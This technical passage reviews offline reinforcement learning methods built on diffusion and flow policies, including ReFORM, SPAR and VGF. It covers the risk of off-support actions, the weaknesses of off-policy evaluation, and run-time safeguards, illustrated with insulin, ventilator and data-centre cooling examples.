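In the steering example, the logged actions are exactly −0.8 and 0.8, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. At time 0 the noise carries no information about the action, so the best velocity points towards the average action, 0. A sample that starts at 0.5 drifts inwards and reaches 0.31 at time 0.38. From then on, only lines from noise to 0.8 pass through its position, so it turns and goes straight to 0.8. Samples that start below 0 reach −0.8 in the same way, and only a sample that starts at exactly 0 stays at 0.

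The computer follows this path in a finite number of steps, and too few steps bring the averaging back. With one step, every sample follows its initial velocity to 0, where the obstacle is. With two steps, 20 per cent still end there. *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026), which develops one-step flow policies for cooperating agents, warns that cutting steps aggressively can lower the quality of the actions.

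Even with many steps, some samples land in the gap between the two peaks, which runs from −0.65 to 0.65. The network's velocity changes continuously, so the map from noise to action is also continuous and must pass through every value in the gap. If the slope of the map never exceeds 100, an interval of noise at least 0.013 wide maps into the gap, which amounts to at least 0.65 per cent of the samples, compared with 58 per cent for the Gaussian.

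A diffusion policy works similarly but adds fresh noise along the way. Training mixes a logged action with noise at one of $N$ levels and teaches a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure Gaussian noise $a^N$ and repeats

$$a^{i-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\Big(a^i-\frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\,\epsilon_\theta(a^i,s,i)\Big)+\sqrt{\beta_i}\,\xi ,$$

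where $\beta_i$ sets the amount of noise at level $i$, $\alpha_i=1-\beta_i$, $\bar\alpha_i$ is the product of the first $i$ alphas, and $\xi$ is a new standard normal draw. The last step leaves out $\xi$.

### Two ways to add reward

Diffusion and flow policies are first trained to imitate the logged actions. In 2022, two groups proposed ways to make a diffusion policy outperform the behavior in its data.

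Wang, Hunt and Zhou added a Q-value term to the training loss. Their method, Diffusion-QL, minimises

$$\mathcal L_d(\theta)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[Q(s,a)],$$

where $\mathcal L_d$ is the error in predicting the noise. They divide $\alpha$ by the average size of the Q-values, so that one setting means roughly the same thing on different datasets. The gradient of $Q$ passes back through all $N$ denoising steps.

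The behaviour-cloning term improves on the squared-error penalty in TD3+BC because it pulls an action towards a peak in the distribution of logged actions rather than the average of all the peaks. But it is still a penalty, so a high enough Q-value can outweigh it. It is also computed only at noisy versions of logged actions, so it hardly constrains a sample that the Q-value term has already pushed elsewhere. The Q-network's training targets also use next actions sampled from the policy, which reintroduces extrapolation error.

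Chen and colleagues' method, SfBC (selecting from behaviour candidates), trains a diffusion model on the logged actions and leaves it unchanged when improving the policy. The policy draws several actions from this model and picks one at random with weights $e^{\alpha Q}$. With $\alpha$ near zero it imitates the log, and with a very large $\alpha$ it always takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. To limit errors in $Q$, the method follows each logged trajectory for different numbers of steps before relying on the Q-network, and keeps the highest of the resulting estimates. In a hospital log, keeping the highest estimate could favour treatments that turned out well by luck.

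SfBC can choose only from actions that the behaviour model proposes. Chen and colleagues therefore call for a very accurate model, since the policy is exposed to extrapolation error if the model proposes actions outside the data, and it cannot choose good actions that the model misses.

Drawing more candidates raises the first risk, as Lin and colleagues' two-cube test suggested. If 0.5 per cent of a model's samples are off-support, a set of 32 has a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a set of 1,024 has a chance of over 99 per cent.

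*GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with mixtures of Gaussians instead of a diffusion model. It scores each candidate action by its average Q-value, minus a penalty for disagreement between several Q-networks, plus a bonus for the action's density under a separate model of the logged data. Because that model is separate, the policy's own probabilities aren't used to judge whether its actions are well supported. With 1,024 candidates, removing the density bonus led to more choices with poor support in the data. GEM trains its value functions in the style of IQL and averaged 89.7 on D4RL's walking and running tasks, compared with 81.6 for IQL.

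The density bonus compares each candidate only with the others in its set, which limits its use for auditing. If every candidate is off-support, the least unusual one still gets a good score. GEM's published violation rate uses the same relative scale, so it can't substitute for an off-support rate computed with a fixed epsilon.

### ReFORM: steering the noise

Zhang and colleagues designed ReFORM to improve on the logged behavior without a copying penalty, so there is no penalty strength to choose. ReFORM trains two flows. The first copies the logged actions, but starts from noise spread uniformly over a ball instead of Gaussian noise. The ball is the smallest that contains every permitted action, so its radius is $\sqrt d$ when each of $d$ action dimensions runs from −1 to 1.

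The second flow moves the noise before the first flow turns it into an action. Training adjusts the second flow to raise the Q-value, while the first still learns only to copy the logged actions. In the steering example, the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. If going right is better, the second flow can move all the noise above 0, so that every action belongs to the right-hand peak. Training does not penalize this, however rare right turns are in the log. If left and right are equally good, the second flow can keep using both halves of the interval.

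The method depends on keeping the noise inside the ball. Suppose the noise is at $z_k$ and the next step would take it to a point $\hat z$ outside. Let $n$ be the direction from the centre of the ball to $\hat z$. ReFORM removes the part of the step that points along $n$, which leaves

$$z_{k+1}=\langle z_k,n\rangle\,n .$$

The length of this vector can't exceed that of $z_k$, so the noise never leaves the ball. In a ball of radius 1, for example, a step from (0.9, 0) towards (1.2, 0.4), which is outside the ball, moves the point round to (0.81, 0.27), which is still inside.

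Zhang and colleagues call this a reflected flow, and they tested it against simpler ways to bound the noise. Squashing the noise with tanh made the gradients vanish, and a squashed Gaussian could not represent two peaks. When they replaced the ball with unbounded Gaussian noise throughout, the policy went far outside the data and learned nothing. These comparisons come from a toy problem and one group of robot tasks.

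The main test used 40 tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated robot problems. The tasks cover one maze for a four-legged robot and three set-ups for a robot arm, with five goals in each. Every goal has one dataset from an expert controller and one from a poor, noisy controller. The table gives the average score over the 20 tasks with each kind of dataset. On each task, 0 is the worst return of any method and 100 is the best.

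| Method | Expert data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |
| DSRL, which steers diffusion noise with a squashed Gaussian | 70 | 36 |
| FQL, a flow policy with a Wasserstein penalty, tuned | 66 | 33 |
| FQL, a tenth of that penalty | 26 | 70 |
| FQL, ten times that penalty | 35 | 7 |
| IFQL, which chooses among flow proposals | 28 | 39 |

ReFORM used the same settings throughout, while DSRL and FQL used settings that their designers had tuned for each environment. But that tuning was for the expert data, and Zhang and colleagues used the same settings on the noisy data. With its best penalty for each kind of data, FQL would score 66 and 70, and ReFORM's lead on noisy data would shrink from 45 points to 8. That is still a good result for ReFORM, which has no penalty to tune.

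ReFORM also failed badly on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On one arm task with expert data, it scored 25 and DSRL scored 97. On one maze task with noisy data, ReFORM scored 5 and the lightly penalised FQL scored 56. On six older maze datasets from D4RL, the tuned FQL averaged 84 and ReFORM 81. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ReFORM learns more slowly from expert data, because nothing keeps the policy close to the expert.

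### What ReFORM's guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that the finished policy stays within the support of the copied policy. This follows because they define that support as the set of all actions the first flow can produce from noise in the ball, and the second flow never moves noise out of the ball.

The guarantee therefore concerns the fitted model, not the data. If the model produces a dose that no clinician gave, that dose counts as supported under the theorem. Zhang and colleagues list errors inherited from the fitted model as a limitation and suggest stricter copying methods or a way to detect the model's mistakes.

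They do not discuss a more specific problem, which is that the fitted support can't have a gap. A ball is connected, and a continuous map sends connected sets to connected sets. The velocity network and the steps that follow it are both continuous, so the actions that the first flow can produce in a given state always form one connected set. When the data have separate peaks, the fitted support must therefore include thin bridges between them.

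With a single action dimension, the bridge covers the whole gap. A flow fitted to the steering data can produce every command between −0.8 and 0.8, so the theorem's definition counts 0, the command that hits the obstacle, as inside the support. This matters little in the copy, because a slope of 100 leaves only 0.65 per cent of samples in the gap. The second flow removes that protection, since it can send noise wherever the Q-value is highest. If the Q-network overestimates the value of 0, the second flow can direct all its noise into the interval of width 0.013 that maps to the gap. The off-support rate would then rise from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent without violating the theorem.

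It isn't clear how often training would find such a bridge. A small error in the noise there produces a large change in the action, which makes it hard for training to settle on the bridge. However, the gradient is also steepest there, and a Q-value that rises from the edge of a peak into the gap would lead the second flow onto the bridge. ReFORM's two-dimensional illustration can't resolve this, because its Q-values are highest in two opposite corners and don't push the policy into the space between them. The 40 task scores don't measure off-support actions.

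Distillation may widen the bridge. To save computing time, ReFORM trains a one-step network to imitate the first flow and passes the gradients of $Q$ through this network. Networks trained on squared error tend to smooth out steep changes, so the one-step network may map more of the noise into the gap.

A density check would reject these actions. In one dimension, the density of the copied policy is the density of the noise divided by the slope of the map. This is 0.5/100, or 0.005, on the bridge and about 4 at the centre of each peak. With epsilon at the 1 per cent quantile, here about 0.14, the check rejects the whole bridge. In several dimensions, the determinant of the map's Jacobian matrix replaces the slope. The check changes ReFORM's constraint from the support of the copied policy to its epsilon-support, which can have gaps.

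### Whether a policy should leave the data on purpose

ReFORM treats an action outside the data as an error. Other work from 2026 treats some of these actions as potentially useful, since the best action may be missing from the data. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tight constraint makes the policy reproduce the data's flaws, while a loose one allows unsupported actions and the value errors that come with them.

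#### The case for staying inside

In *SPAR*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gradient of a learned Q-function is unreliable near the edge of the data. A neural network can have sharp false peaks just outside the logged actions, and a policy that follows the gradient will move to them.

SPAR trains a policy to copy the logged actions, then freezes it. A second network learns small corrections to the copied action. It generates several corrections, weights them by a cautious Q-value and learns from the weighted set, so this version never uses the gradient of $Q$. At deployment, SPAR applies a correction only when the cautious Q-values predict an improvement.

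Searching near the copied action also requires less data. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the number of samples needed to find a good action grows as the width of the search region to the power $d$, the number of action dimensions, so halving the width in six dimensions cuts the number of samples by a factor of 64. But the best action may lie outside the region.

They also prove that averaging two corrections causes little drift. If the good corrections lie on a smooth surface with curvature at most $\kappa$, any point on the straight line between two corrections a distance $d$ apart is at most $\kappa d^2/8$ from the surface. With $\kappa=1$ and $d=0.1$, this bound is about 0.001. A step along the gradient of $Q$ generally drifts off the surface in proportion to the step's length.

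For corrections 1.6 apart, as in the steering example, the bound is 0.32, which offers little protection. The copied policy in that example outputs 0, so a region wide enough to reach either side of the obstacle is centred on the obstacle, and a correction to the left and one to the right average to zero. The proof also assumes a single correction for each state, but the printed training loss lets the correction vary with a random input, so a flexible network could keep the two corrections separate. Zhao and colleagues report state-of-the-art scores on D4RL, but SPAR's safety argument is convincing only for small adjustments around one way of acting. A simpler version of SPAR, meant for data with one peak, does follow the gradient of $Q$ and so lacks even this protection.

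*Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) is closer to ReFORM. It trains an actor to choose the noise for a one-step flow policy and backpropagates the gradients of $Q$ through that policy. It outperformed behavioral cloning and earlier noise-steering methods on OGBench and on real robots. ReFORM's experiments did not include real robots.

#### The case for going outside

The designers of *ISEP* object that strict constraints, including IQL's in-sample learning, waste good actions that are rare in the log. ISEP mixes IQL's estimate with the values of actions sampled from the current policy:

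$$(1-p)\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\mathcal D}\big[L_\tau(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big]+p\,\mathbb E_{\hat a\sim\pi}\big[(Q(s,\hat a)-V(s))^2\big],$$

where $L_\tau$ is IQL's asymmetric loss. At $p=0$ only logged actions count, and at $p=1$ only the policy's own. To avoid averaging the two kinds of action, ISEP chooses one kind at random for each policy update. It uses a flow policy so that both can keep their own peaks.

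In a test with 10,000 logged actions spread evenly over a square from −2 to 2 on each axis, the best action was at (2, 2) and a danger zone lay at (4, 4). The policy did well with $p$ at 0.3 or 0.5, but entered the danger zone with $p$ at 1. The test is better evidence that raising $p$ is risky than that it is necessary, because the log already contains about six actions within 0.1 of the best one on both axes. In a second test, 10 per cent of the logged actions came from the best region. ISEP found that region at $p=0.5$ and missed it at $p=0$, but a method like ReFORM, which stays inside the data and ignores how often each action appears, could also have chosen it.

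On six D4RL datasets of mediocre walking and running, the flow version of ISEP averaged 83.9, compared with 73.6 without the flow, 78.9 for Diffusion-QL and 67.7 for IQL. Changing the policy family therefore accounts for more of the gain over IQL than the new value estimate does.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, go further from the data. Their method, VGF, draws five actions from a copied policy and moves each one uphill on the Q-function for a fixed number of steps:

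$$a_i\leftarrow a_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(a_j,a_i)\,\nabla_{a_j}Q(s,a_j).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the step size, $N$ is 5, and $k$ measures how similar two actions are, so neighbouring actions move together. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value among the five. Xu and colleagues show that the result can fall outside the epsilon-support of the copy, and present this as an advantage. In their illustration, where the log covered only mediocre actions, VGF reached the better region nearby, but choosing the best of 20 actions from the copy could not.

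The number of steps limits how far VGF can move an action. If $k$ never exceeds 1 and the slope of $Q$ never exceeds $c$, $L$ steps of size $\varepsilon$ move an action by at most $\varepsilon Lc$. With a step size of 0.1, five steps and a slope of 1, an insulin change of +3 can rise to at most +3.5. But if a false peak gives $Q$ a slope of 10, the same settings allow +8. Zhao and colleagues' objection applies here, because the limit is loosest where the Q-function is least reliable. Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the MMD between the copied and moved actions, but that limit doesn't keep the moved actions on-support either.

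VGF had an average success rate of 55 per cent over nine groups of OGBench tasks, compared with 40 per cent for FQL. On a small puzzle, VGF reached 75 per cent and FQL 30 per cent. VGF failed most clearly on a giant maze, where it succeeded 3 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for ReBRAC, a method with a simpler policy.

#### Weighing the two sides

ReFORM and VGF have not been compared directly, but both papers include FQL and the same simulated task with two cubes. On that task, VGF had a success rate of 70 per cent and FQL 29 per cent. With expert data, ReFORM averaged 85 on its relative scale and FQL 27. The scales differ, so these figures can't rank ReFORM against VGF. They do suggest that a policy can achieve much of the improvement while staying within the data, once it no longer has to match how often each action appears.

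Going outside the support is most justified where the gap is narrow and $Q$ changes smoothly. The harmless gap at +2.5 in the insulin log is such a case, and a strict constraint would keep the policy out of it for no good reason. A change of +5 for a patient with falling glucose is the opposite case. A setting like $p$ or the number of VGF steps treats both cases the same, because it doesn't depend on the distance to the nearest evidence or the harm an error would cause. Simulated benchmarks don't reveal this problem, since a mistake there only lowers a score.

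Dong and colleagues try to correct the values instead. At every update they add $\eta(Q^\mu-Q)$ to the usual target, where $Q^\mu$ estimates the value of taking an action and then following the behaviour policy. This lowers estimates that are far above what the clinicians' practice would achieve. But $Q^\mu$ is itself an extrapolation for actions that no clinician took, so the correction is weakest for those actions, where it is most needed.

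### Time, tuning and auditing

A diffusion policy runs its network once for each denoising step, and the steps must run in sequence. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' measurements, IDQL, a diffusion method, took 2.0 milliseconds per decision with 10 steps and 20.4 with 100. GEM took about 1.3 milliseconds whether it scored one candidate or 2,048, because a graphics processor handles them in parallel, though memory use rose fourfold. A 20.4-millisecond delay limits a robot to about 49 decisions a second, but it doesn't matter for an insulin infusion that staff adjust every hour or so.

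Several groups have therefore tried to shorten the process. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (Liang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) trains a network to jump between distant points on the path from noise to action. It requires a long jump and a shorter one to produce matching distributions, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), so the policy can act in one step or a few. These learned jumps avoid the failure of a single ordinary step in the steering example.

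ReFORM also takes longer to train, at about 80 minutes per million updates, compared with 40 for FQL and 35 for IFQL. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that FQL needs many more runs to find a good penalty. VGF avoids training a separate policy, but the best number of steps differs between tasks. Xu and colleagues recommend more steps when the Q-function generalises well and none when it extrapolates badly. An engineer with only a hospital log cannot reliably tell which case applies.

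ReFORM also required some choices that its claim of constant settings leaves out. Training took from 1 million to 10 million updates depending on the task, and the maze tasks used the lower of two Q-values while the others used the average. These choices applied to all the methods compared, so they don't make the comparison unfair, but someone with a new dataset would still have to make them.

Flow policies need a separate step to keep actions within device limits. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) passes the flow's output through tanh, but logged actions exactly at a limit then cause the same problem as with a squashed Gaussian. Standard flows also assume a continuous range of actions, so they give every single dose zero probability, including a complete stop. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes versions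 for discrete actions that replace the smooth path with random jumps between options. These would suit a pump that allows only fixed changes.

Large robot-control models such as Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GR00T already use flow policies. Saied and colleagues approximated these two models with Gaussians and found little change in success rate.

Flow and diffusion policies are harder to audit than Gaussians because they have no simple formula for the density. *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* calls the likelihood of a flow policy intractable, although calculating it for a single dose requires only one slope. The engineer can still measure the off-support rate, which requires only samples from the policy. The density model of the log should be separate from the flow that generates the doses, because a flow that has wrongly learned to produce a dose may also assign it a high density.

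## Evidence and safeguards before deployment

A reviewer can measure how often a policy proposes off-support actions using only the logged states and the policy's proposals. The log contains no evidence of what those actions would do to a patient, since nobody took them. Any estimate of the policy's return therefore depends on an assumption about their effects, which often isn't apparent from the estimate.

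### What reweighted logs leave out

Importance sampling estimates a new policy's return by reweighting the logged rewards. It multiplies each reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability for the logged action to the behaviour policy's:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i|s_i)}\,r_i .$$

Suppose a policy chooses actions covered by the log 95 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 0, and an uncovered action with a reward of −100 the other 5 per cent. The policy's true value is −5, but the estimate is 0 however many decisions the log contains, because the uncovered action never appears in it.

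Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimate's average error is minus the expected reward from unsupported actions. In effect, the estimate gives those actions a reward of zero, and whether that is too high or too low depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 200 to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it moves the true value from −5 to 195 and the estimate from 0 to 190, so an estimate that was 5 too high becomes 5 too low.

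The weights provide a partial check. They should average 1, but here they average 0.95, because 5 per cent of the policy's probability falls on actions missing from the log. The check requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which hospitals don't record. If the engineer estimates them with a Gaussian, the check can miss the problem. In the insulin example with two dosing habits, if the same fitted Gaussian is both the policy and the model of the clinicians, every weight is exactly 1 and the policy's estimated return equals the clinicians', although half its doses are off-support.

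In longer treatments, the weights for successive decisions multiply. By the earlier calculation, a policy with an off-support rate of 5 per cent has only 24 per cent of its infusions covered from start to finish, and the log contains evidence about only those. Policies that output a single action are even harder to evaluate. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that the weight is zero whenever the policy proposes a different control from the logged one. If an engineer executes the mean of a Gaussian policy, the weight would be zero for almost every decision.

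### Fitted models guess in the same place

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) doesn't use importance weights. It trains a Q-network for the finished policy and averages the predicted values over starting states. The training targets include the predicted value of the policy's own next action, so the network extrapolates wherever the policy chooses actions the data doesn't cover.

A simulator fitted to the log can also be wrong about actions the log doesn't contain. If steering left and steering right both avoid an obstacle, a smooth model may predict that steering straight ahead avoids it too. Good accuracy on held-out decisions doesn't rule out this error, because those decisions don't include steering straight ahead either. Even without such gaps, accurate predictions are weak evidence of good control. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), notes that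 researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their models to the energy saved.

Doubly robust methods combine a fitted model with reweighting, which corrects the model's errors only on actions that appear in the log. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) tested such an estimate as a safety check on policies that recommend new items, and almost half of the unsafe policies passed. In the simulations of *DOLCE* (2025), the errors of reweighted, fitted and doubly robust estimates all rose sharply as the share of unsupported actions grew. The paper's own estimator, which separates the effects of past and current circumstances, avoided most of this error.

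A confidence interval around the estimate can be narrow even when it is centred on the wrong value. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that these intervals usually depend on modelling assumptions and provide no principled way to detect a support mismatch.

*Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Sun, 2024) addresses errors in sparse regions inside the data. In an artificial problem with 50 states and four actions, rarely visited state-action pairs were more prone to large errors in estimated cost. The method multiplies the estimated cost of a pair seen $n$ times by $1+\alpha/\sqrt n$. With $\alpha=2$, this doubles the estimate for a pair seen four times and adds 10 per cent for one seen 400 times, but an estimate of zero stays zero. The version for continuous problems measures sparsity only among states, so it can't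 detect a gap between two dosing habits.

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, show why a reviewer needs to see coverage alongside estimated return. They trained policies for mechanical ventilators on the records of 12,572 intensive-care patients. Two of the policies chose continuous settings, such as the volume of each breath, together with a categorical ventilation mode. The third used bins. To measure coverage, they fitted a separate model to the logged states and actions and averaged the log-likelihood of each policy's choices:

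| Policy | Estimated return | Log-likelihood of its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not reported |
| IQL, continuous and categorical settings | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL, binned settings | −5.42 | −28.5 |
| EDAC, continuous and categorical settings | −3.02 | −38.1 |

EDAC, a pessimistic method that uses many Q-networks, had the highest estimated return and the worst coverage. The estimate may be high because EDAC's actions are better or because the estimate is wrong, and we can't tell which from the log. Yousuf and colleagues chose each policy from the best-covered tenth of its saved versions, but this rule only compares those versions with each other. If every version takes actions outside the data, the best-covered tenth does too.

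Comparing histograms of the settings is a common check, but it did not reveal the problem. A policy can match the overall distribution of breath volumes and still give individual patients the wrong ones. The volumes chosen by clinicians and by a trained policy looked similar overall, but the log-likelihood of EDAC's volumes was −168, compared with −12 for IQL's.

Converting bins back into exact settings can also take a policy outside the data. When Yousuf and colleagues binned the IQL policy's choices and replaced each with the most common value in its bin, the log-likelihood fell from −0.38 to −36, or to −619 when they used the bin's mean instead. A reviewer should therefore measure coverage on the exact values the device will receive.

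### Checking estimates against simulated patients

A simulator based on physiology can estimate the effect of a dose that no clinician gave in the logged data. The simulator has errors too, but they don't come from gaps in that data.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of evidence. They trained policies on 11,585 patients, with 13,440 possible combinations of ventilator settings. They then ran each policy on 98 "digital twins", simulated patients based on a model of the heart and lungs. The safety test required acceptable oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure:

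| Policy | FQE score from the log | Safety limits met on the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| CQL | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL, the paper's own method | 0.87 | 48.0% |

In the log-based test, CQL scored far better than the clinicians, but on the twins it met the safety limits less often than they did. T-CQL came first in both tests, although it led the clinicians on the twins by about four patients in 98. Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. The log-based score rewards survival and less severe illness, while the twin test checks blood gases and pressure. The training records also came from a US hospital, while the twins represent patients in Aachen.

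A simple check, comparing predicted returns with the highest possible return of about 1, caught the worst policy. An ordinary Q-learning method predicted higher returns than this in unfamiliar cases, and its policy met the safety limits on only 22 per cent of the twins. CQL's predictions stayed below 1, so passing this check is not strong evidence of safety.

Log-based estimates can also be accurate. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained insulin policies on data from a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. The policies used a Beta distribution over the permitted infusion rates, and the pump delivered its mean. FQE predicted the policies' returns on unseen virtual patients fairly well when the training data kept the original timing of decisions.

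When Frost and colleagues averaged the data into fixed time windows, as 43 of the 50 medical studies they reviewed had done, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the policy that produced the data.

Averaging also makes the off-support rate unreliable. If a pump runs at 0 units per hour for one hour and 4 for the next, a two-hour window records a rate of 2. Nobody set the pump to 2, but that value counts as covered under a density model fitted to the averaged data. The engineer should therefore measure coverage on the original decisions.

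The accurate predictions on unaveraged data were made under favourable conditions. The log held 10 million transitions from one simulated clinician who chose doses at random from a smooth distribution, so it probably had no gap like the one between two dosing habits. A hospital can't assume FQE would work as well on its own records. Few medical studies include this kind of test. Of the 50 in the review, 45 relied on historical data alone, two used a simulator and three ran a prospective trial on people.

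### How many trials a rare failure needs

A low off-support rate can still produce an off-support action in many patients. At 0.1 per cent per decision, the probability of at least one in 720 hourly decisions, or 30 days of treatment, is

$$1-0.999^{720}\approx 0.51.$$

Most off-support actions may do no harm. If one in 100 is harmful, the chance of harm over the 30 days is about 0.7 per cent, or about seven harmful doses across 1,000 such patients.

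A small trial would probably miss this. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A policy with no failures in 98 patients could still have a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent, and successive decisions for one patient are not. If 100 patients each receive 28 decisions, the resulting 2,800 decisions are closer to 100 independent trials.

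Choosing test cases carefully makes off-support actions easier to find. Suppose they all occur in 1 per cent of states. The off-support rate in those states is then 10 per cent, and 30 simulated decisions there have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. The engineer can find such states in the log without treating anyone, but only a physiological simulator or a supervised trial can show how the actions affect a patient. The engineer also needs to reweight the failure rate from such a test before applying it to ordinary patients.

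### Safeguards at run time

Because testing can't rule out rare failures, engineers often place a safeguard between the policy and the device. Each usual safeguard prevents some failures but introduces others.

**Hard limits** reject actions that break a fixed rule, such as a maximum infusion rate. They are easy to check and don't depend on a learned model. But a limit on dose alone would allow an increase of 5 units per hour for a patient with falling glucose. A rule against any increase when glucose is low would prevent this. Someone has to anticipate each danger to write a rule for it, and the rule will occasionally block the right treatment.

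Yousuf and colleagues restricted the binned policy to the combinations of ventilator settings that clinicians had used in the log, which were 1,870 of the 26,880 possible. However, a combination used for one patient remains available for every other. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a stricter version that removes the actions unsupported in the current situation and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This version can never choose the best action if that action is missing from the log, even when the log contains many similar actions in similar situations. It also has to consult the logging policy at every decision.

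**Projection** replaces an off-support action with the nearest covered one:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a'\in C_\epsilon(s)}\|a'-a\|.$$

If the density model is right, projecting each action to the nearest covered one stops every off-support action in a familiar state. But the nearest covered action may be the wrong one. In the example with two dosing habits, the covered changes lie within 0.77 of 0 or +3. If the Gaussian's mean is +1.49, projection gives +0.77, and if it is +1.51, projection gives +2.23. Because projection depends only on distance, a tiny difference in the patient's readings can change the dose by almost 1.5 units per hour. When the policy samples its doses, 37 per cent of decisions are exactly +0.77 or +2.23, which clinicians almost never chose.

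Projection also makes the executed policy different from the one the reviewer evaluated. Every executed action is now within the support, so the off-support rate of those actions can't serve as a warning. The engineer should repeat the evaluation with the safeguard in place, record the original proposals and report how often projection changes them. Building the restriction into training may reduce the mismatch. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with an insulin-dosing algorithm designed to keep actions within a safe strategy, which patients can adjust on a sliding scale.

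Smoothing the output causes a similar mismatch, and can turn commands that pass a support check into one that fails it. The average of three steering commands of 0.8 and two of −0.8 is 0.16, which steers toward the obstacle. GEM, the candidate-selection method of Wang and colleagues, executes only the best-scoring candidate by default, but has an optional setting that averages the best-scoring candidates and carries the same risk.

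**Fallback** hands control to an established controller when a detector flags the state or the proposed action. This avoids choosing a replacement from the density model. However, the established controller may receive a patient in a state it has never handled, particularly if the policy's earlier doses caused that state. Repeated switching can also produce a sequence of doses that neither controller would have given alone.

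The fallback depends on an accurate detector. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' diffusion detector flagged 58 per cent of moderately altered robot actions and 0.86 per cent of logged ones. At those rates, if 0.1 per cent of actions were off-support, the chance of missing at least one in 720 decisions would be 26 per cent, compared with 51 per cent without a detector. The detector would also raise about six false alarms over those decisions, or 15 for every correct alarm.

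Human confirmation can catch errors that the density model misses, because a clinician may know something that the record omits. It is practical for decisions made once an hour, but not for a robot that acts 50 times a second. If false alarms are frequent, staff may start approving proposals without much thought. A dose between two customary ones is also hard to spot, since +1.5 looks like a sensible compromise to someone who has seen both 0 and +3.

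Yousuf and colleagues leave the decision and the responsibility with the physician, but warn that a recommendation may still bias the decision. Offering a range instead of a single value doesn't remove this risk, because it can steer clinicians towards a poor choice within the range. A reviewer therefore has to test the clinician and the system together.

### Covered actions can still be harmful

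All safeguards that rely on the log permit common actions, but clinicians sometimes give harmful treatment. In a study that Yu and colleagues cite, only about 37 to 42 per cent of patients received ventilation that followed lung-protection guidelines. A support constraint fitted to such records would allow many settings that the guidelines advise against. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may propose an unsafe action if it appears in the dataset, and they plan to work with clinicians to identify such actions.

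The engineer could delete the harmful records first. In a version of this approach, *Safe-Support Q-Learning* keeps only transitions that avoid unsafe states, fits a behaviour policy to them by maximum likelihood and penalises the new policy for departing from the behaviour policy. In continuous problems, both policies are Gaussian or squashed Gaussian. According to the paper, running the fitted behaviour policy isn't strictly guaranteed to be safe, because maximum likelihood may give some probability to states outside the safe data. The method therefore uses that policy only as a constraint in training.

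Deleting the unsafe records also removes the evidence that those actions are dangerous. In the paper's grid-world test, the Q-values of unsafe actions stayed at their starting value of zero. This is harmless in the standard version of the game, where reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If every reward were negative, zero would be the highest value in the table, and the penalty for leaving the behaviour policy would have to outweigh that error.

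The method was tested only on this grid world, FrozenLake, and on CartPole, a simulated pole balanced on a cart. It learned well when the behaviour policy was a hand-made safe controller, and it generally kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with similar scores. When the behaviour policy for continuous actions was fitted to a dataset, the scores were low and the Q-values inaccurate, which the paper attributes to errors in the fitted policy. A hospital would also have to fit the behaviour policy to a dataset, and it would lack a precise definition of an unsafe state.

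### Trials on working cooling systems

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive real-world test here. Policies trained on 15 to 20 months of records from two data-centre server rooms ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024, setting each cooling unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes. They used 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy per unit of server energy than the conventional controllers, and the cold aisles never exceeded their 25°C limit.

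The policy outputs a single action, so it has no Gaussian tails. The training objective favoured high Q-values and consistency with a learned model of the room's physics, and it penalised squared error from the logged actions. The consistency term is meant to help the policy generalise beyond the narrow range of the old controllers. Zhan and colleagues did not report an off-support rate, so it isn't clear how far the policy's actions fell outside the data.

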